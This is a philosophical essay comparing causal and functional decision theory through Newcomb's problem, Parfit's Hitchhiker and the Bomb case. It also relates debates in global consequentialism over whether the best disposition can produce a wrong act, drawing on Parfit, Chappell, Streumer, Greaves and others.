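Garfinkel also pointed out that philosophers usually consider self-effacement a weak reason to reject a moral theory. Many people think utilitarianism is self-effacing, because calculating consequences takes a lot of effort and other people dislike those who do it. The comparison with CDT only partly holds. A perfect reasoner would have no trouble with the calculations, but a CDT agent does badly in Newcomb's problem however well she reasons. The dislike of calculating people is a closer parallel, because it also depends on how others respond to the kind of person you are, and flawless reasoning wouldn't remove it.

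### Two principles that conflict

Garfinkel saw the disagreement as a conflict between two attractive principles. According to "Don't Make Things Worse", it is not rational to take decisions that will definitely make things worse. According to "No Self-Effacement", the correct criterion should not tell people to follow some other procedure. He argued that no criterion can satisfy both.

In Parfit's Hitchhiker, paying the driver after reaching the city definitely leaves the hitchhiker $1,000 poorer, so "Don't Make Things Worse" forbids it. But when the driver stops, a person who will obey that principle has a far larger expected loss than a person who will pay. A criterion that forbids paying and also judges procedures by their expected results must therefore recommend a procedure that violates that criterion.

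R_CDT satisfies "Don't Make Things Worse" and is self-effacing. The rival criterion, which Garfinkel calls R_UDT, counts an act as rational only if it comes from the procedure that would produce the most expected value when followed over a lifetime. R_UDT avoids self-effacement in these cases but implies that one should take Left in Bomb. Garfinkel thought this implication was a worse fault than self-effacement, though he admitted he could offer little beyond his own intuition. Bensinger objected that a general policy of following "Don't Make Things Worse" makes things worse. He is right about the policy, but the principle is about individual decisions, so a two-level theorist can agree with him and keep the principle.

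A third participant suggested that there might be no correct criterion. Arrow's theorem shows that no system for ranking candidates can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, and perhaps the same is true of criteria of rationality. If everyone agrees that CDT never makes things worse and that UDT is better as a general policy, it isn't obvious what is left to argue about. Garfinkel thought this possible, but he found it more natural to give up one of the principles than to give up on a correct answer, just as someone who decides that God can't be all-knowing, all-powerful and all-good may drop one of the attributes and still believe in God. The third participant replied that we have less reason to expect a single correct criterion. Bensinger asked what would make a principle like "Don't Make Things Worse" correct.

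Garfinkel doubted that the answer matters much in practice. Both criteria seem to recommend building AI systems that take one box, even when the boxes are transparent. He was less sure about cases where agents might cooperate without causal contact.

### Success as the test of rationality

Bensinger had a more positive reason for rejecting R_CDT. He placed MIRI's work in a tradition that Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, traces through several earlier philosophers. Greene thinks that if we hold people's goals fixed and remove all differences in their abilities, beliefs and luck, the most rational people should be those who tend to do best, since it would be odd if being rational put them at a disadvantage.

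Greene treats a decision problem as an imaginary experiment. An experimenter varies one thing, the independent variable, and holds fixed whatever it doesn't affect. If she varies the act in Newcomb's problem, the prediction stays fixed, and taking both boxes always earns $1,000 more than taking one. If she instead varies the agent's decision theory before the prediction is made, the prediction changes with it, and agents whose theory recommends one-boxing end up with about a million dollars. Both experiments measure causal effects. On this view, one-boxers and two-boxers can agree about causation and how to calculate expected utility, and disagree only about what to vary.

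Causal decision theorists often answer that the predictor rewards irrationality. Greene replies that the predictor rewards predicted one-boxing, whatever the agent's reasons for it. A demon who killed everyone who accepted causal decision theory would be different, because he would respond to the theory itself. Greene excludes such cases, just as a researcher would ignore a trial in which someone had poisoned all the patients who took the real drug.

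But the experiments don't settle which variable matters for rationality. MacAskill can accept both results, using one to evaluate acts and the other to evaluate procedures. Greene's case for varying decision theories depends on the idea that rationality shouldn't be a handicap, but a two-level theorist will say that it sometimes is one.

The causal version of Greene's approach also doesn't always agree with FDT. If the prediction was made before the agent was born, no theory she adopts can affect it, and the experiment would test whatever process produced her. So if the predictor in Bomb died before the agent's birth, this approach gives her no reason to take Left. Greene mentions FDT as a possible way around such limits, because it relies on logical dependence rather than causation or time.

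### Winning by definition

In June 2026, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog renewed the attack on FDT in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. The blogger argues that decision theories are about which decisions are rational, not which dispositions are desirable or how to program an AI. On this view, something like FDT might describe good dispositions, such as refusing blackmailers, but once a threat has arrived, the rational act is to pay.

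He adds a case in which everyone falls into a deep sleep. A 99.9% accurate predictor wakes only those who would cut off a leg thirty years after waking, for no further benefit. FDT implies that a person who has woken should eventually cut off her leg. Bentham's Bulldog finds this crazy, because by then she is certain to be awake whatever she does. The case has the same structure as Parfit's Hitchhiker, with a leg in place of the $1,000, and many people think that the hitchhiker should pay. The main differences are that the sacrifice is greater and that the long delay makes the original benefit feel remote.

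MacAskill's argument that FDT doesn't produce the most utility is weaker in one respect. He claims that followers of EDT do better in the smoking lesion case because they smoke less and are healthier on average. But if the lesion doesn't affect which theory people accept, followers of EDT have it as often as everyone else, so they get cancer at the same rate and miss out on the pleasure of smoking. Greene's experiment gives this result too, since neither the act nor the theory influences the lesion.

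A commenter on LessWrong called the restriction of decision theory to rational acts tendentious and told the author he was "welcome to define [his] way to victory". The complaint about the restriction is fair, because if "rational" applies by definition to acts judged one at a time, FDT addresses a different question and nobody has refuted it. The examples are a stronger argument against FDT, because a reader can find it irrational to take Left or cut off a leg without accepting any definition. Supporters of FDT can make the same mistake by defining a rational act as one that comes from the best policy. Bentham's Bulldog asks them for an argument against separating beneficial dispositions from rational ones. Demski's point about instability is the obvious candidate, but the post doesn't discuss it.

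Some commenters questioned the charge of instability. One, who preferred EDT to both CDT and FDT, called it wishful thinking to suppose that the true theory of rationality must give consistent advice over time. Another questioned the comparison behind the charge. Suppose an employer declines to hire a follower of CDT, expecting him to steal, and a supporter of FDT says the applicant would have done better to adopt FDT beforehand. This assumes that he could have bound himself by deciding to follow FDT. But if so, he could presumably have bound himself not to steal in some other way, and CDT would have recommended doing so.

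## Can the best disposition produce the wrong act without contradiction?

Moral philosophers have long argued over the same question about motives. Consequentialist moral theories judge things by how good their outcomes are. The best-known versions judge acts, and global consequentialism also judges everything else this way. Ord finds the idea in Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick, and quotes three modern statements of it. Derek Parfit wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that consequentialism covers desires, dispositions, beliefs, the climate and even the colour of our eyes. Shelly Kagan added atoms, sewer systems and suns. Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, who coined the name, said that the right motives for a person are the ones whose possession has more value than that of any others she might have had.

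Pettit and Smith judged motives directly, instead of by the acts they lead to, because some effects of a motive don't depend on any act. If people know that someone keeps her promises, they can plan around her before she promises them anything. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell made the same point in the comments on his blog post *Evaluative Non-Integration* (2008), and gave Newcomb's problem as an example.

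In Parfit's best-known case, Clare can either give her child some benefit or give a stranger a much greater one, and she benefits her child out of love. Parfit supposes that the best motives for Clare to have include this love. Her act is still wrong by consequentialist standards, since helping the stranger would have done more good. Parfit calls it blameless wrongdoing, because blaming Clare or making her feel guilty could only weaken a love that is for the best overall. Chappell discusses a father in the same position and sees no problem in saying that he is both good for having the best character available to him and bad for failing to do the best act.

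Someone who became a one-boxer in time to influence the prediction resembles Clare. According to CDT, she gives up $1,000 for nothing when she leaves the second box, but she has no reason to regret being the kind of person who does so. The cases differ in two ways, though. First, Clare's love usually leads to good acts, whereas CDT implies that a one-boxing disposition leads to the wrong act every time it operates in Newcomb's problem. Second, Clare would do better with a more finely tuned disposition. A commenter on Chappell's post imagined a neuroscientist who switches off a father's love whenever it is about to lead him astray. A one-boxer would gain nothing from such a switch if the predictor could foresee it, because the predictor would then leave the opaque box empty.

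### The inconsistency objection

Robert Adams drew attention to the conflict in 1976 with the case of Jack, who is so keen to see all of Chartres cathedral that he stays too long, misses dinner and has to drive for hours that night to find a room. His enthusiasm is the best motive for him to have, because it makes the whole visit better, but leaving earlier would have been the best act. Some philosophers think that such cases make global consequentialism inconsistent. McDougal (2022), in *When a Free Act Costs a Motive*, sets out the usual argument, which applies to any disposition D and act A:

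1. The agent ought to have D.
2. She ought to do A.
3. If she ought to have D and ought to do A, then she ought to have D and do A. (This principle is called agglomeration.)
4. If she ought to have D and do A, then she can have D and do A. ("Ought" implies "can".)
5. She can't have D and do A.

The first four steps imply that she can do both, which contradicts the fifth.

In Newcomb's problem, D is the one-boxing disposition and A is taking both boxes. The argument leaves out when each "ought" applies. Suppose the predictor examines the agent on Monday and she faces the boxes on Tuesday. Global CDT implies that on Monday she ought to have D, but that on Tuesday she ought to take both boxes and be disposed to do so.

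Ord gives a medical example of an "ought" that changes over time. A patient needs two doses of the same drug a week apart, and mixing drugs would kill her. Drug A is slightly better than drug B, so before treatment starts, her doctor ought to give A both times. But a doctor who gives B at the first appointment ought to give B at the second.

The dates don't remove every conflict. Suppose a second predictor will examine the agent on Wednesday and offer her a new pair of boxes on Thursday. On Tuesday, Global CDT implies both that she ought to take the two boxes in front of her and that she ought to be a one-boxer, because being one when she is examined on Wednesday will get her more money on Thursday.

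She may be able to do both. If D is only a strong tendency, she can act out of character on Tuesday and still be a one-boxer on Wednesday. But the lapse might change her, which would cost her the $979,000 that one-boxers gain on average. If the chance of that is more than 1 in 979, the expected cost exceeds the $1,000 she would gain, and CDT itself recommends taking one box on Tuesday. A real conflict arises only if D rules out two-boxing altogether.

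Bart Streumer thinks Clare's love does rule out helping the stranger. He argues in *Can consequentialism cover everything?* (2003) that consequentialism can cover only things that belong to a combination that agents can bring about. If D rules out two-boxing, an agent choosing on Monday can be either a one-boxer who takes one box or a two-boxer who takes both. The first combination is far better, so judging combinations would remove the verdict that the one-boxer acts wrongly.

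Brown (2005), in *Blameless Wrongdoing and Agglomeration*, replied that Streumer's argument was an old one, that it left agglomeration unstated, and that a consequentialist could simply reject that principle. Ord's example shows why someone might reject it. Brian can go to the pub or stay at home. Staying at home and working would be best, but if he stays he will in fact watch television, which is worse than going to the pub. Ord says that Brian ought to stay at home and work rather than go to the pub, and also that he ought to go to the pub rather than stay at home. These claims don't conflict, because they compare different alternatives. Similarly, Global CDT can imply that an agent ought to be a one-boxer rather than a two-boxer, and ought to take two boxes rather than one, without implying that she ought to do both.

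Streumer (2005), in *Semi-global Consequentialism and Blameless Wrongdoing*, accepted that he had relied on agglomeration but denied that rejecting it would rescue the view. Rejecting it does at least leave open which combination of disposition and act an agent should choose. An agent who knows on Monday that D rules out two-boxing still has to choose a combination, and the better one includes the act that is wrong according to Global CDT.

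Greaves (2020), in *Global consequentialism*, also defends the theory against the charge of inconsistency. According to McDougal, she gives different replies for possibilists, who judge an option by the best the agent could go on to do, and actualists, who judge it by what she would in fact go on to do. For possibilists, Greaves argues that an act isn't right if the best motives rule it out. For actualists, she suggests rejecting agglomeration. If D rules out two-boxing, the possibilist reply makes the theory consistent by giving up the claim that the one-boxer ought to take both boxes. MacAskill's two-level view includes that claim, so it needs the actualist reply.

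### Unwilling or unable?

It isn't obvious that a disposition ever makes an act impossible. Skidmore (2017), in *Does ‘Ought’ Imply ‘Might’?*, points out that someone who prefers coffee will normally choose it over tea but can still choose tea. He tests the opposite view on Elinor Mason's character Angela, who is so lazy and malevolent that trying to improve her motives would make things worse. Her motives are therefore the best she can have. Skidmore imagines her driving past a toddler who is drowning in a wading pool. If her motives make her unable to stop, saving the child isn't an option, and she does the right thing by driving on. Skidmore finds this conclusion absurd. Gitlesen (2016), in *Doing the Best We Can’t*, accepts the similar conclusion that if psychopaths can't be moved by moral considerations, they never do anything morally wrong.

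Skidmore's point helps MacAskill, since a firm one-boxer may be able to take both boxes even if it is certain that she won't. But it doesn't fully answer the objection. If her dispositions determine her acts, she would take both boxes only if she had a different disposition, so she still can't do so while having D.

McDougal has a reply that allows for this. A mother is carrying her daughter, and her son wants her to pick him up too. She would have to put her daughter down first, and her daughter's tantrum would be worse than the boy's fussing. Picking him up is therefore wrong, although she is able to do it and its effects would be good. In the same way, Jack can leave the cathedral early, but only by having a different motive, which would spoil his visit. Leaving early is wrong because that loss would outweigh the benefit.

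A causal decision theorist can't use this reply without giving up part of her theory. On Tuesday, with the second predictor still to come, taking both boxes would require the agent not to have D, and without D she would probably find an empty box on Thursday. McDougal's standard therefore makes two-boxing wrong, even though two-boxing doesn't cause her to lack D. McDougal acknowledges that the reply counts the drawbacks of an act's necessary conditions as well as its effects, whereas CDT counts only effects. The reply also removes the conflict by making the one-boxer's act right, but MacAskill wants to say that act is wrong.

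Adams's own complaint was that a person who is content to do what he knows is wrong doesn't take morality seriously, which is not a complaint about logic. Skidmore answers by comparing this person to Jack, whose guide tells him that the cathedral burned in 1194. Jack knows he will probably misremember the date as 1195 but doesn't bother to write it down. Nobody would call him irrational for this, although he is knowingly letting himself form a false belief. The comparison works well for Newcomb's problem, where the mistake costs $1,000 and the disposition behind it is worth nearly a million. It works less well for Bomb, the case in which an agent can save $100 by taking a box that she can see contains a bomb. If the predictor has yet to simulate her, global CDT may recommend that she be disposed to take that box, and if she later acted on that disposition after seeing the bomb, she would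 burn to death.

### What does it mean to call a disposition right?

If "the right disposition" just means "the disposition with the best effects", Global CDT's claim about dispositions is a tautology, and a supporter of FDT could accept it as readily as MacAskill does. Ord notes that Parfit and Kagan call motives "best" and keep words like "ought" for acts, while Pettit and Smith call both motives and acts "right". MacAskill follows Pettit and Smith. Ord says one difference between "best" and "right" is that only "right" requires the thing to be possible. We can sensibly discuss the best superpower to have, but it would be odd to call one the right superpower for somebody who can't have any.

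That is a small addition, and Greaves finds it unclear whether global consequentialism improves on a theory that simply stresses which motives, characters and rules are best. A version of Global CDT modelled on the latter theory would say that the one-boxing disposition has the best effects and that two-boxing is the right act. It would not risk inconsistency, because it would apply "ought" only to acts.

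Thornley, in *Is Global Consequentialism More Expressive Than Act Consequentialism?*, argues that judging motives as right or wrong doesn't let consequentialists say anything useful that they couldn't say already. His example is Sarah, a doctor who secretly kills one healthy person and uses the organs to save five patients. Even if her act is right by consequentialist standards, something still seems wrong, and a global consequentialist can say that Sarah ought to have more compassionate motives. Thornley replies that an act consequentialist can say that she ought to develop such motives, since developing them is an act. If this would take too long to be worth starting now, the act consequentialist can say instead that the killing is evidence that Sarah has acted wrongly at other times and will do so again.

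CDT can make the same substitution. It already implies that anyone who expects to meet a predictor should become a one-boxer if she can. Global CDT differs only about people who never had that chance. Thornley discusses a version of Sarah who exists for only a moment, with ruthless motives she didn't choose. He thinks her motives are unfortunate but nothing about her is wrong. A program would be in a similar position if it was created as a two-boxer and a predictor examined it immediately. Global CDT implies that the program has the wrong disposition, at least if it could have had another one. Ordinary CDT implies only that the program was unlucky, which seems enough.

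McElwee (2020), in *The Ambitions of Consequentialism*, doubts that good effects make a motive right. Suppose Bob could help Andrea out of compassion or out of a desire to humiliate her lover, and the spiteful motive is more likely to succeed. McElwee thinks most people would still call compassion the right motive, because it is a fitting response to her suffering. Similarly, a detective might sleep better if he believed the man in the cells was the murderer, but that is no evidence of the man's guilt. It is at most a reason to try to acquire the belief, and trying is an act. McElwee concludes that consequentialists can make most sense of "the right x" as "the x there is reason to act to bring about".

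This would leave MacAskill's advice intact but change his description of it. If a rational disposition is one that responds correctly to reasons, and CDT is right about what the reasons are, then the rational disposition in Newcomb's problem is to two-box. The one-boxing disposition would be useful if acquired early enough, but it would not be rational. Chappell seems to have moved in a similar direction since his early post. McElwee credits him with an earlier argument for much the same conclusion, and in *Consequentialism*, Chappell (2024) rejects as a dogma the idea that only one normative question arises about a person's character.

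### Does rightness pass from dispositions to acts?

MacAskill's view is incompatible with David Gauthier's principle that acts are rational if they come from useful dispositions. Justin Fisher sides with Gauthier in his disposition-based decision theory, and so does a commenter on MacAskill's post, who would call an act right if the agent that CDT tells you to build would do it. Parfit rejected the principle, as did Chappell in the LessWrong post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*.

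Another of Chappell's blog posts, *Acts and Meta-Acts* (2009), contains a good reason to reject it. Streumer had said that consequentialists should see no important difference between doing an act and bringing it about that one does it. Chappell replies that bringing it about may have effects that the act itself doesn't. In Newcomb's problem, making oneself a one-boxer early enough is worthwhile because it puts the million in the box. Taking one box later doesn't have that effect. The reasons for building a one-boxing agent are therefore not reasons for the agent to take one box.

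A threat makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose a gang demands $1,000 a month from shopkeepers and burns down the shop of anyone who refuses. The gang is good at judging who would never pay, and it usually leaves those people alone. Over ten years, a shopkeeper who is disposed to pay loses $120,000. One who is disposed to refuse has a 1% chance that the gang will misjudge her and burn down her $500,000 shop, which is an expected loss of $5,000, so the disposition to refuse is better.

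Now suppose that the ten years are nearly over and the gang has so far left a refuser alone. On its last day in town, it misjudges her and demands $1,000. Nobody else will ever hear what she does. If she pays, she loses $1,000, and if she refuses, she loses her shop. On Gauthier's principle, it seems she should refuse, because her disposition has been so useful. Yet refusing would cost her $499,000 more than paying and gain her nothing. It is more believable, as Parfit says, that it was rational to have the disposition but would be irrational to act on it now.

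A defender of the principle could say that the shopkeeper's disposition to refuse is no longer in her interest, so the principle doesn't recommend acting on it. But if we judge dispositions by their value at the moment of choice, the best one is a disposition to pay. The principle then agrees with CDT here and in Parfit's Hitchhiker, where a disposition to pay the driver is worthless once the hitchhiker is safely in the city. The commenter's rule has the same ambiguity, since CDT would have recommended ten years ago that the shopkeeper build an agent that refuses, but would recommend today that she build one that pays.

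To get a different answer from CDT, the defender has to judge the disposition by the good it did earlier. He can point out that the gang would have seen through a disposition that lapsed as soon as it stopped being useful, so she could have had the ten peaceful years only by being someone who would refuse even now. This explains why she needed a firm disposition, and Parfit and MacAskill can accept that, but it doesn't give her a reason to let the shop burn.

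The size of the loss may affect our judgement. If the gang threatened only to break a $2,000 window, many people would respect her for refusing. In real life, though, standing up to a gang can discourage the next threat or encourage the neighbours, and those benefits are absent here.
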